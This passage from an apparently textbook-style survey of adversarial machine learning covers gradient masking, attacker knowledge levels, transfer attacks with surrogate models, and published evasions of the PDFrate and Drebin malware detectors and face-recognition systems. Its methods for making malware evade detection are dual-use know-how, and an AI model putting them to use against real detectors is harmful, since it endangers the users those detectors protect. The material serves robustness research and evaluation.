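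Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack on the dropout detector failed, with the detector catching 60 per cent of the examples. The attack had to fool the classifier, keep the network's answers consistent and change the image only slightly. But the measure of consistency varied by several orders of magnitude, so no setting could balance it against the other two aims. Carlini and Wagner then sampled many copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and searched for an image that all of them would assign to the target class. This raised the success rate to 98 per cent. The attacker had the same knowledge both times, but a tester who stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector worked.

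Some defences cause this kind of failure by leaving the attacker without a useful gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the toy detector rounds each feature to the nearest whole number before scoring it. At (3, 1), a tiny change to either feature has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never moves. A black-box attacker who has trained a smooth surrogate can follow the surrogate's gradient instead, and it could easily point towards (2, 0), which the detector accepts. In that case the white-box attack does worse than the black-box one, although the white-box attacker could have used a surrogate too.

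A white-box attacker who knows about the rounding can keep it when calculating the score but leave it out when calculating the gradient. The gradient is then (2, 1) again, and the attack proceeds as before. *Obfuscated Gradients* introduces a general version of this technique, which substitutes a smooth approximation for any step that blocks the gradient.

Its results for a defence called thermometer encoding show how misleading a masked gradient can be. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and most tiny changes to the pixel leave the row unchanged. The accuracy figures below are for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's designers had also trained it on adversarial examples.

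| Attack on the encoded network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The designers' own white-box attack | 80% |
| Examples made on a different network | 67% |
| White-box attack with the smooth approximation | 30% |

The result in the second row should have been a warning, because an attack that used none of the encoded network's parameters reduced its accuracy more than one that used them all. A network with similar adversarial training but no encoding kept 47 per cent accuracy, so the encoding had made the network more vulnerable.

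*Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018 and whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients. Adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's designers had set. The other two used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The better of these kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack, while an ordinary network scores about 95 per cent on unaltered images. The 47 per cent figure dates from 2018 and doesn't indicate what current classifiers can withstand. It also covers only L∞ changes, and training on these provides limited protection against other kinds.

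An attacker may not need the parameters to get around a masked gradient. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, describe a gray-box attacker who sees the network's logits but not its parameters. This attacker trained a smooth surrogate to reproduce the logits on noisy images and used it to defeat thermometer encoding without knowing the network was defended.

*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five signs that a test is suffering from masked gradients:

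- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust the test, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise. They argue that it isn't, because some masked gradients don't produce these signs.

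A tester can at least avoid relying on one attack. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running several and counting an image as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 40 images out of 100 and another fools it on a different 30. Accuracy is 60 per cent under the first attack and 70 per cent under the second, but only 30 per cent against an attacker who can try both. If the set includes black-box attacks, the reported accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy under those attacks alone.

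### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle is often given as a reason for testing classifiers white-box, but it lets the owner of a cipher keep the key secret. If a classifier's parameters are the key, as in Papernot and colleagues' comparison with code-breaking, the principle requires the owner to assume only that the attacker knows everything else. *Obfuscated Gradients* similarly argues that any convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can submit queries.

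The owner of a cipher can lock an attacker out by replacing a leaked key, but the owner of a classifier may gain very little by retraining it after its parameters leak. Carlini and Wagner trained two undefended digit classifiers on separate halves of a dataset, which gave them different parameters, and 98 per cent of the adversarial examples they made for one also fooled the other. The attacker would, however, need to make larger changes to the inputs.

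Random choices that the classifier makes afresh for every input are more like a proper key, but they don't necessarily protect it as well as one. One of the 2018 defences resized each image by a random amount and added a border of random width. Its designers reported 32.8 per cent accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a search over many more of the random settings as "computationally impossible". *Obfuscated Gradients* carried out such a search by averaging the gradient over random samples of the settings, and accuracy fell to zero. The attacker never learned which setting the classifier would choose, but didn't need to, because one altered image worked under nearly every setting. A good cipher prevents an attacker from preparing one message that works under nearly every key.

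Biggio and Roli distinguish between security by obscurity, which depends on hiding information from the attacker, and security by design, which assumes that the attacker already has it. Demontis and colleagues' version of the malware detector Drebin is an example of security by design. It limits the size of each weight so that the score depends on many features. If the absolute weights add up to 1, changing a feature that has all the weight lowers the score by 1, but changing one of 1,000 equally weighted features lowers it by only 0.001. An attacker who knows every weight still has to change many features, which may break the malware.

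## Knowing the feature space

An attacker who has every weight in a malware detector also needs to know which features the weights apply to, how the detector calculates them from a file, and how to change them. An attacker may know the list of features but not how the detector calculates them, or know both and be unable to change any feature that affects the result. Papers often combine all three kinds of knowledge into one assumption about "the feature space".

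The toy detector scores a file as 2·x1 + x2 − 4 and flags anything above zero. The attacker's file is at (3, 1) and scores 3. If the attacker changes the author's name, wrongly believing that the detector checks it, the score is still 3.

Knowing that x1 is related to suspicious system calls may not be enough either. Suppose the file makes 30 such calls in 10,000 instructions. If x1 is the number of calls per thousand instructions, it starts at 3, and adding 10,000 harmless instructions halves it to 1.5. If x1 is the number of calls divided by ten, it also starts at 3, but the added instructions don't change it.

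Finally, x2 might be a reputation score that another company maintains. The attacker can't change it, so the whole reduction must come from lowering x1 by 1.5. An attacker who could change both features would need to move the file an L2 distance of only 1.34.

Research on images can usually assume that an attacker knows the features and can change them. The features are pixel values, which anyone can read, and someone with a digital image can set each pixel independently. This is why Sharif and colleagues could reasonably assume that the people wearing their printed glasses knew the feature space. In malware, spam and fraud detection, an attacker may be unable to see or change some of the features. A spam filter may use the sender's history as well as the words in the message, and a bank may compare a payment with the customer's past spending, which a thief with a stolen card can neither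 see nor rewrite.

Some features are public but outside the attacker's control. Suciu and colleagues studied a system that uses Twitter posts and public vulnerability databases to predict which software flaws criminals will exploit. An attacker can read both sources but can add data only to Twitter.

### Perfect, limited and zero knowledge

Biggio and Roli base their levels of attacker knowledge on the tuple (D, X, f, w), which stands for data, features, algorithm and parameters. A hat again marks an estimate.

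| Level | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | D, X, f, w |
| Limited knowledge with surrogate data (gray-box) | D̂, X, f, ŵ |
| Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner (gray-box) | D̂, X, f̂, ŵ |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ |

Perfect knowledge includes the training data, which "white-box" access usually doesn't. An attacker with surrogate data collects similar examples and uses them to train the same kind of classifier as the target, in order to estimate the target's parameters. An attacker with a surrogate learner trains a different kind of classifier, either because they don't know which kind the target is or because computing an attack against it would be too difficult.

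Despite the name, a "zero knowledge" attacker has four estimates, including one of the features. Biggio and Roli argue that this one is unavoidable, because the attacker learns something useful from a query only if their change to the object affects at least one feature.

In this scheme, the attacker's knowledge of the features is incomplete only at the last level, where their knowledge of everything else is incomplete too. An attacker with the exact training data and algorithm but an incomplete list of features doesn't fit any of the four levels, although the tuple can describe them as (D, X̂, f, ŵ). An early attack on a working malware detector included this kind of attacker.

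### The attack on PDFrate

PDFrate, an online malware detector, scored PDF files with a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. The score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious". In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked the version of PDFrate that its designers had trained on a public collection of about 10,000 files.

The PDFrate detector used 202 features, such as the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, and its designers had published descriptions of 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov wrote their own software to measure these 135 and found a way to change 68 by adding content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. They could increase but not decrease 33 of the 68.

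Every attacker in the study had this knowledge of the features. They differed in whether they also had the training files and whether they knew the algorithm and its settings. Those without the training files used a similar number of files from other sources. Those who didn't know the algorithm trained a support vector machine as a surrogate.

The attackers used two methods, mimicry and a gradient attack. Mimicry changes a malicious file's feature values to match those of a benign file as closely as possible. The attackers tried this with 30 benign files and kept the version that did best against their own surrogate classifier. The gradient attack, which Biggio and colleagues published in 2013, lowers the surrogate's score while steering towards feature values that are common among benign files. Only the attackers with a support vector machine used it, because a random forest has no usable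 gradient.

Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training set. PDFrate scored 97 of them at 100 per cent. They prepared each attack offline and submitted only the finished files. The table shows the more effective method in each case.

| Known besides the features | Method | Median PDFrate score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gradient | 34% |
| Algorithm | Mimicry | 37% |
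| Training files | Gradient | 29% |
| Both | Mimicry | 28% |

When the attacker knew the algorithm as well as the features, the median for mimicry fell from 42 to 37 per cent. The attack seems slightly worse in this case because the researchers tried only mimicry, although an attacker who knew the algorithm could also have trained a support vector machine and used the gradient attack.

These figures are scores, not evasion rates, because PDFrate let users decide what score was too high. If a user had rejected everything above 50 per cent, at least three-quarters of the files would have got through in every case except mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features.

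Having the training files also helped the attacker predict PDFrate's scores. A random forest trained on the substitute files gave the mimicry files a median score of 18 per cent, but PDFrate gave them 37 per cent. When the attacker trained the forest on the real training files, it gave a median of 29 per cent and PDFrate gave 28.

Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features was the main cause of PDFrate's insecurity, and that the training data and algorithm were helpful but not crucial. For this detector, the results support the claim about the data and algorithm, since having both of them lowered the best median only from 34 to 28 per cent. The results don't really test the claim about the features, because the study had no attacker who lacked knowledge of them. Šrndić and Laskov knew of no good method for such an attacker and left the problem for future work. They did show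 that an attacker can manage without knowing every feature. Their attackers never identified 67 of the features and had no direct way to change another 67.

### Hiding features and restricting changes

Suciu and colleagues tested these two limits separately in their work on the FAIL model. They used Papernot and colleagues' saliency-map attack on images of handwritten digits, with 100 attempts in each test.

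To hide features, the researchers cropped a border from every image the attacker saw, which simulated an attacker who didn't know how wide a camera's view was. The attacker trained a surrogate on the cropped images and attacked it. The researchers then restored the borders and tested the altered images on the target. In other tests, the attacker had the target network, but the researchers discarded any changes near the edge of the image.

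| Limit on the attacker | Success against the attacker's own model | Success against the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Sees 62% of the pixels | 86% | 7% |
| Sees 32% of the pixels | 67% | 3% |
| Can change 62% of the pixels | 80% | 80% |
| Can change 41% of the pixels | 80% | 34% |
| Can change 18% of the pixels | 80% | 4% |

(The paper describes 62 and 32 per cent as the shares of pixels hidden from the attacker. But cropping three or six pixels from each side of a 28-by-28 image leaves 62 or 33 per cent of it, so these must be the shares the attacker could still see.)

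Comparing the second and third rows with the first exaggerates the value of secret features, because the unrestricted attacker had the target itself and the other two had to use a surrogate. Surrogates did badly in these tests even when nobody hid any pixels. Attackers who trained a smaller network than the target fooled it in 10 or 20 per cent of attempts, and those who lacked some of the training data did so in 18 or 19 per cent. Hiding the border still made a considerable difference, and Suciu and colleagues consider feature secrecy the most important factor in reducing the attack's success. The attacker would also have had little warning that the attacks would fail on the target, since they still worked well against the surrogate.

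The last three rows probably understate what a restricted attacker could do. Success against the attacker's own model stayed at 80 per cent however few pixels could change, which suggests that the attacker planned each attack as though there were no restriction. An attacker who knew which changes would survive could search only among those. All these figures come from a single, fairly weak attack on small images.

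### From features back to files

Even an attacker who knows all the features may calculate a feature vector that no real file could have. One of the gradient attacks on PDFrate called for a file size of −426,760 bytes and a PDF version of −4. It also called for an author's name that had a length of zero but contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. Šrndić and Laskov's software got as close as it could, producing a file of 26,782 bytes with an 11-character author's name.

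A detector's software can turn any file into features, but there is usually no procedure for turning features back into a file. This is called the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many files may share one feature vector, and some vectors correspond to no file. *Tarallo* (2025) describes the same difficulty for detectors that examine the sequence of system calls a program makes. *PhantomCall* (2026) therefore distinguishes between feature-space attacks, which alter the feature values directly and may not produce a valid program, and problem-space attacks, which alter the program itself.

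Images largely avoid the problem because any set of pixel values within the permitted range is an image. An attacker who has a neural network's parameters can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. Software that counts the fonts in a PDF provides no such gradient, so the attacker has to edit the file and see how the features change.

Changing one feature may also affect others. In the toy detector, let x1 again be the number of suspicious calls per thousand instructions, but let x2 now be the program's length in tens of thousands of instructions. Padding the program to N times its original length divides x1 by N and multiplies x2 by N, so the score becomes

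6/N + N − 4.

Doubling the length reduces x1 to the required 1.5 but raises x2 to 2, and the score falls only to 1. The lowest possible score is about 0.90, when N is about 2.45. The vector (1.5, 1) would evade the detector, but padding cannot produce a file with those features.

The attacker would need another approach, such as rewriting the program to make fewer suspicious calls. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a variant that evades the classifier and still works as malware may not exist, in which case a better search algorithm won't help.

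Testing a detector only on altered feature vectors can misrepresent the threat. PDFrate's designers tested an attack on feature vectors that replaced the six most important features with random values typical of benign files, and it severely reduced the detector's accuracy. Šrndić and Laskov got a similar result with ten features, but on real files the same attack had some effect when it targeted one or two features and was otherwise ineffective. They could directly change only five of the ten features, and each further change caused more unintended ones.

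The designers had also proposed defending against this attack by including examples of it in the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked against the attack the designers had expected, but that accuracy fell below 10 per cent against mimicry.

### Constraints on real objects

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define evasion as a search over changes to the object itself. Let z be the original object, φ the map from objects to features, and T a sequence of changes. The attacker looks for the T that solves

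minimize f(φ(T(z))),

where f is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the class the attacker wants. The attack succeeds if f is below zero. The changes also have to satisfy four constraints:

1. The attacker must be able to make them. For example, it may be possible to add code but not remove it.
2. They must preserve what matters about the object, so malware must still do its damage.
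3. The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. The changes must survive any processing that takes place before classification, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Sharif and colleagues designed their printed eyeglasses to meet the first three constraints. The fourth is harder to meet, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that the original glasses weren't robust to changes in lighting and distance from the camera.

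They write the features of the finished object as x + δ + η, where x is the original vector, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. In the padding example, doubling the program's length gives a δ of (−1.5, 0) and an η of (0, 1). The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance for software, because adding one piece of code may require adding more code to make it work.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a real object can evade the classifier only if some permitted change to its feature vector would do so. This condition isn't sufficient, as the padding example shows, but they show that it becomes sufficient if the attacker can also produce every permitted feature change in a valid object, which is roughly true of digital images. Most attackers don't need that much control, because one evading vector is enough if they can build an object that has it.

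An owner could use the first condition to rule out attacks on a particular file by showing that no permitted feature vector evades the detector. But the set of permitted vectors would have to include everything a real attacker could produce, which is hard to establish for software.

### Evading Drebin with working apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on the Android malware detector Drebin and on the version that Demontis and colleagues had hardened by spreading the score over more features. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge.

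The attack added code from benign apps to the malware and ensured that the new code never ran, so the app's behaviour stayed the same. Code that contains one benign feature often contains other features, some of which may look malicious. The researchers estimated the side effects of each piece of code in advance and discarded any that would raise the score overall.

They attacked 5,330 malicious apps caught by the ordinary detector and 4,108 caught by the hardened one. Whenever the code-transplanting software ran without errors, they obtained a version that evaded the detector. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to modify, and none took more than about 33 minutes.

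The 100 per cent success rate excludes apps on which the transplanting software failed. Pierazzi and colleagues plausibly blame bugs in the research tool, but a real attacker using the same tool would have had those failures too. They tested the finished apps only by installing and starting them on an emulator, though the transplanted code never runs and so shouldn't interfere with the malware.

The hardened detector forced the attacker to add more features. But the apps that evaded detection had similar overall statistics whichever detector was used, and the vast majority were within the usual range for benign apps. Counting changed features therefore overstated the protection from hardening, since one piece of transplanted code can add many features at once. The attacker knew everything about the detector, so the experiment did not test how much keeping the features secret would have helped.

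### Recent attacks with incomplete feature knowledge

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos et al., 2026) tests an attacker who doesn't know the target's exact features and sees only its labels, "benign" or "malicious". The attacker practises on a surrogate detector, which is trained on different data and may also use a different algorithm and different features. By trial and error, the attacker's software learns a general policy for choosing which changes to make and when to query the target.

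The researchers tested this attack on seven Android detectors and three feature sets, and it succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time on average. This was a relative improvement of 20.9 to 39.2 per cent over earlier attacks, which the researchers allowed to make the same changes to the malware.

This may not conflict with Suciu and colleagues' finding that secret features are a strong defence, because the three feature sets have a lot in common. One is Drebin's, another is a subset of it, and the third extends it by grouping similar system functions. All three come from inspecting the app rather than running it, so an attacker who has the wrong list still knows what kind of features to change. The attacker also gets feedback from the target, which Suciu and colleagues' attacker did not. The results don't show how well the attack would work against a detector that relied on runtime behaviour or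 a secret reputation score.

McFadden and colleagues also argue that researchers should separate the set of changes available to an attacker from the strategy for choosing among them. If a paper introduces a new set and a new strategy together, a higher success rate doesn't show which one was responsible. The set of changes also affects how well a defence works. After the researchers trained a detector on examples from a white-box version of their attack, that version succeeded less than 17 per cent of the time, but the protection weakened when the attacker gained changes that the defender hadn't trained against.

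An attacker may not need to know the exact features if adding enough content changes nearly all of them. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that adding useless content can alter almost any static feature, meaning one measured without running the file. It proposes monotonic detectors, whose score can never fall when a feature's value rises. However, Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware raised many false alarms and reduced the detection rate by an average of 13 per cent.

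The toy detector is monotonic, so an attacker who can only raise its features can't evade it. But adding content can lower a feature. If x1 is the number of calls per thousand instructions and x2 is a reputation score, doubling the program's length without adding calls changes its features from (3, 1) to (1.5, 1), and the detector accepts it.

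## Knowing similar training data but not the model

Someone who emails malware to a company usually can't test it on the company's detector first. They may still be able to collect malicious and harmless files similar to the detector's training data. With these files they can train a surrogate model, compute an attack from its parameters, and send the result to the detector without having queried it. The attack is black-box with respect to the detector, although the attacker computes it with white-box access to the surrogate.

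The attack relies on transferability, the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. A surrogate may match the target's accuracy on ordinary files and still be a poor guide, because the attacker needs the two models to respond similarly to changes in the input.

### Attacking with estimated weights

The toy detector scores a file as 2·x1 + x2 − 4, so its gradient is (2, 1). Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate on similar files and gets weights of (1, 1). If they follow the surrogate's gradient, they lower both features equally. Each unit of L2 distance in that direction lowers the real score by 3/√2, or about 2.12, compared with 2.24 in the best direction. Bringing the file at (3, 1) down to a score of zero therefore takes a distance of 1.41 instead of 1.34, about 5 per cent more.

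Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a general rule. If u is the surrogate's gradient and v is the target's, an attack with a small L2 budget achieves this fraction of the white-box effect:

R = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and the distance is multiplied by 1/R. For the toy detector, R is (1 × 2 + 1 × 1)/(√2 × √5), or about 0.949, which gives the extra 5 per cent. A cosine of 0.5 would double the distance, and with a cosine of zero the attack would not change the score. This rule is exact for linear scores, but for other classifiers it holds only while the gradient stays roughly constant.

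How much a wrong estimate hurts the attacker also depends on the distance measure. Under an L∞ limit, only the signs of the weights matter, so an attacker with weights (1, 1) does as well as one with the real weights. A wrong estimate could hurt much more if the attacker may change only one feature. The surrogate weights x1 and x2 equally, so the attacker might choose x2, which would have to fall by 3, when lowering x1 by 1.5 would be enough.

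The attacker also doesn't know when to stop changing the file. If the surrogate's full score is x1 + x2 − 3, the file reaches the surrogate's boundary at (2.5, 0.5), where the real score is still 1.5 and the real detector flags it. Without feedback from the target, using the whole budget is safer than stopping as soon as the file evades the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues designed their attacks this way.

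### A hundred PDF files

In their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues compared an attacker who had the trained classifier with one who had similar data but not the classifier. The targets were malware detectors that counted about 100 keywords in PDF files. Each detector was trained on 500 files. The less informed attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and trained surrogates on 100 other files from the same collection. Both attackers could add up to 50 keywords to a file but couldn't remove any.

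The fully informed attacker almost always evaded a linear support vector machine by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker with 100 files was only slightly less successful. The detector's simplicity probably helped this second attacker, because the best attack on a linear score keeps adding whichever keyword lowers it most. That keyword was usually "/Linearized", which appears mainly in legitimate files, so a surrogate could get most of the other weights wrong and still be useful.

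In the main experiment, the target labelled the attacker's 100 files, which is a form of querying. However, Biggio and colleagues report similar results with the true labels, because the targets classified almost all the files correctly. A more serious limitation is that a real attacker is unlikely to have files from the same collection the owner used.

The experiment also showed why an attacker with a surrogate may want to imitate known benign files. A classifier's score is poorly constrained far from its training examples, so the surrogate and the target can easily disagree there. Moving towards regions with many benign files keeps the attack where the surrogate is more reliable. Imitation was essential against neural networks, whose scores were so flat in places that plain gradient descent often couldn't start. It reduced the success rate against linear detectors because it led the attacker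 along a less direct path.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) studied much larger differences between surrogate and target. The study used handwritten digits and five kinds of classifier: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

To vary the data, they split 50,000 training images into five separate sets and trained one classifier of each kind on each set. Adversarial examples made on one logistic-regression model fooled the others more than 94 per cent of the time. The rate between neural networks was at least 49 per cent. The other three kinds were somewhat more resistant.

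To compare different kinds of model, they trained five kinds of classifier, each on all 50,000 images. The support vector machine misclassified 91 per cent of the adversarial examples made on logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87 per cent. The neural network was the hardest target, with error rates from 0.8 to 38 per cent depending on which model the examples were made on. A majority vote of the five classifiers still misclassified 44 per cent of the examples made on logistic regression.

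These rates are for large changes. Most of the attacks in the second experiment moved pixels by a quarter of their full range, which anyone would notice. The examples made on the decision tree were changed by only about 1 per cent on average, compared with 11.5 per cent for the others, so their transfer rates aren't comparable.

### What makes a good surrogate

Papernot and colleagues used a logistic-regression model that was much simpler than their neural network, yet the adversarial examples crafted on it transferred very well. Demontis and colleagues offer an explanation based on three quantities: the size of the target's gradient, how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with it, and how much the surrogate would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample of data.

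The larger the target's gradient, the less closely the surrogate's gradient has to align with it. If a white-box attack needs a distance of only 0.1 and the attacker is allowed up to 2, a surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's is good enough, as long as the linear approximation holds. This helps explain how a crude surrogate can fool a very sensitive classifier.

The last quantity is a reason to prefer simple surrogates. A flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training sample, which produce small dips in its score that a model trained on other data wouldn't have. An attack that ends in one of these dips fools the surrogate but may not fool the target.

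Demontis and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to distinguish the digits 8 and 9. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900 with the true labels, without querying the target. For each learning algorithm, they trained a simple version and a complex one, mainly by varying how strongly training penalized large weights. The simple surrogates produced attacks that transferred better on average, and reducing their training data to a fifth made little difference. Tests on Android malware led to the same main conclusions.

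Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's came closer to white-box success. But an attacker can't measure alignment without the target's gradient, so the practical advice is to use a strongly regularized surrogate. The attacker then has to make larger changes, because simple models are harder to fool.

Transfer also depended on the type of change the attacker could make. Random forests have no gradient, but attacks computed on other models easily fooled them in the digit tests. One tree labelled an image "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an attack that raised this pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed its answer. Attacks that altered nearly every pixel were likely to cross a threshold like this on every path through a tree. In the malware tests, the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 features, and the forests were much more robust.

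Without a neural network's parameters, an attacker can need changes far more than 5 per cent larger. On undefended digit classifiers, Carlini and Wagner's attacker needed changes about two and a half times as large without the parameters. If the networks were linear, that would correspond to a cosine of about 0.4.

### Why a chosen class is harder to reach

The tests by Demontis and colleagues had only two classes, so any wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted. With more classes, an attack can make the classifier choose a wrong class that isn't the one the attacker wanted.

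The three-person face recognizer from the section on attack goals gives A, the attacker, a score of 5, B a score of 3 and C a score of 1. A white-box attacker who moves the photo 3 units towards C is recognized as C. Suppose the attacker instead uses a surrogate whose direction towards C is wrong by 30 degrees.

| Direction of the 3-unit move | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly towards C | 2 | 3 | 4 | C |
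| 30 degrees off, towards B | 1.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 | B |
| 30 degrees off, away from B | 3.3 | 1.3 | 4.5 | C |

In the second row the attacker has dodged but not impersonated C. Moving further in the same direction wouldn't help, because B's score would stay exactly 2 above C's. An attacker who only wanted to dodge could aim at B, the nearest class, and an error of 30 degrees would raise the distance required from 1 to at most about 1.15. Impersonation requires the target's score to exceed every other score, so each additional class adds a way for a misaligned attack to fail.

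*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows how unevenly a classifier's errors can be spread across classes. The attack used a surrogate, trained in this case on the target's own outputs, to fool a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. As the changes grew, the classifier labelled most of the altered digits as 4 or 8. The attack didn't aim for a particular class, but few of those examples would have helped someone who needed the label 2.

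One-to-one face verification differs because the system makes only one comparison, so an impersonation attempt cannot fail by matching a third person. Zhou and colleagues found that impersonation can succeed on an unseen network even when dodging fails. The claim that targeted attacks transfer less well is therefore most likely to hold for classifiers that choose among many classes.

### Is it worse to lack the architecture or the data?

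In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues separately varied the attacker's knowledge of the architecture and of the training data. They trained five face-recognition systems to identify the same 100 people and attacked one test photo of each person. An attacker without the architecture combined surrogates built on the other four architectures. An attacker without the training data used different photos of the same 100 people. The table averages the dodging rates over the five systems.

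| Change to the photo | Neither known | Training data known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Eyeglass frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Coloured grid on a face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

The researchers made all these changes digitally. The last column covers white-box attacks on the target model itself, on the assumption that someone with the data and architecture could reproduce that model exactly. In practice, training involves random choices, so a second run would usually produce different parameters.

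Tong and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters much more than the training data. The difference is very large for eyeglasses and stickers, but there are two problems with interpreting it.

The attacker who lacked the training data still had photos of the same people from the same public dataset. The comparison therefore shows only that having the owner's exact photos helped little. It doesn't test an attacker whose data is substantially different.

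The other problem is that an attacker who knew the architecture may also have known the target's starting weights. Tong and colleagues started each system from a publicly available face-recognition model, added a final layer and continued the training. If they built the surrogates the same way, as their description suggests, a surrogate with the right architecture began with the same learned weights as the target. The 55 per cent for eyeglasses would then partly measure the benefit of knowing which public model the owner had started from. An attacker who knew only the architecture and had to train from scratch could do much worse.

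Papernot and colleagues' results in *Practical Black-Box Attacks* show that the choice of layers had a considerable effect on whether attacks transferred, although the paper describes a "limited impact", which seems to contradict the finding above. A surrogate with the same architecture as the target produced examples that fooled the target 76 per cent of the time, while eight other architectures achieved between 43 and 66 per cent. The gap narrowed only with larger changes to the inputs, when the other architectures levelled off between 72 and 80 per cent.

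The remaining disagreement could be due to how the surrogates were trained. Papernot and colleagues trained theirs on the target's outputs, including outputs for inputs chosen to reveal where its decisions change. That should correct some of the errors caused by using the wrong layers. Tong and colleagues trained theirs only on the identity of the person in each photo, which gave the surrogates no information about the target's mistakes. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study trained surrogates both ways against the same target.

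Other differences between the studies could matter as much. Papernot and colleagues changed every pixel of simple images, and in the face-recognition results the architecture mattered least for attacks that changed every pixel. For one of the five systems, the whole-image attack succeeded less often when the attacker knew the architecture (81 per cent) than when the attacker knew neither component (87 per cent). The attacker who knew the architecture used one surrogate, while the other used four, and fooling several different models at once may have prepared the attack better than fooling one similar model.

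The evidence about data is more consistent. When Papernot and colleagues started their surrogate's training with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad instead of 150 from the standard dataset, the MetaMind classifier's error rate fell only from 84 to 79 per cent. Šrndić and Laskov's attack on PDFrate also gained relatively little from having the owner's files. But Suciu and colleagues found that surrogates trained on part of the data did about as badly as surrogates with a smaller network.

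An attacker who already has good similar data probably gains more from learning the architecture than from obtaining the exact training set, especially if the architecture identifies a public model. But the attacker's data still matters. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, point to evidence that attacks become much less successful when it has little in common with the owner's.

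### Public models as surrogates

An attacker may not need to collect data or train a model, because companies and researchers publish trained models for many common tasks. The attacker can download one and compute white-box attacks on it. Suya and colleagues count such an attacker as starting with no data, but point out that the attack still benefits from any overlap between the target's training data and the public model's training data, so they also classify the attack by how similar the two datasets are.

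Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found that most research on attackers who cannot query the target assumes they have data or public models that closely match the target's data. They found no attack designed for someone with plenty of poorly matched data and no queries, although they think this situation is likely to be common. For example, an attacker might have a large general collection of photographs and want to fool a medical image classifier. Published success rates may therefore overstate how well an outsider could attack a specialized system. Suya and colleagues also warn that public models may be harder to find in security-critical fields.

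Much of the research tries to keep an attack from exploiting the peculiarities of one surrogate. Some methods average the gradient over several steps or over altered copies of the image, and others attack several models together. On the toy detector, surrogates with weights (1, 1) and (3, 1) both point slightly the wrong way, but their average, (2, 1), points exactly the right way, although averaging can't remove an error that all the surrogates share.

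Public face-recognition models already make useful surrogates for dodging. Leonenkova and colleagues (2026) computed phone-screen patterns on three open models. These patterns fooled a commercial camera about twice as often as earlier attacks did, so better methods can make a large difference without any new knowledge of the target. Kaznacheev and colleagues' 2025 forehead patch transferred from ArcFace to FaceNet, but this is weaker evidence because FaceNet is very sensitive to anything covering the forehead.

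Comparisons between transfer methods are often less fair than they look, because researchers usually give each method the same number of steps, while a real attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of time. Suya and colleagues found that some methods succeeded more often when given equal time, because they could run more steps. They also note that attackers need better ways to choose which altered image to submit. This matters most to an attacker with a single attempt, who may have hundreds of images that fool the surrogate and no way to test which will fool the target.

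## Seeing only the model's outputs

An attacker who has only a surrogate must guess whether an attack will work on the target. One who can submit inputs to the target and see its answers can test a change, adjust it and try again, without having the parameters or any training data. The number of attempts this takes depends on what each answer contains:

- **All scores.** The target returns a number for every class.
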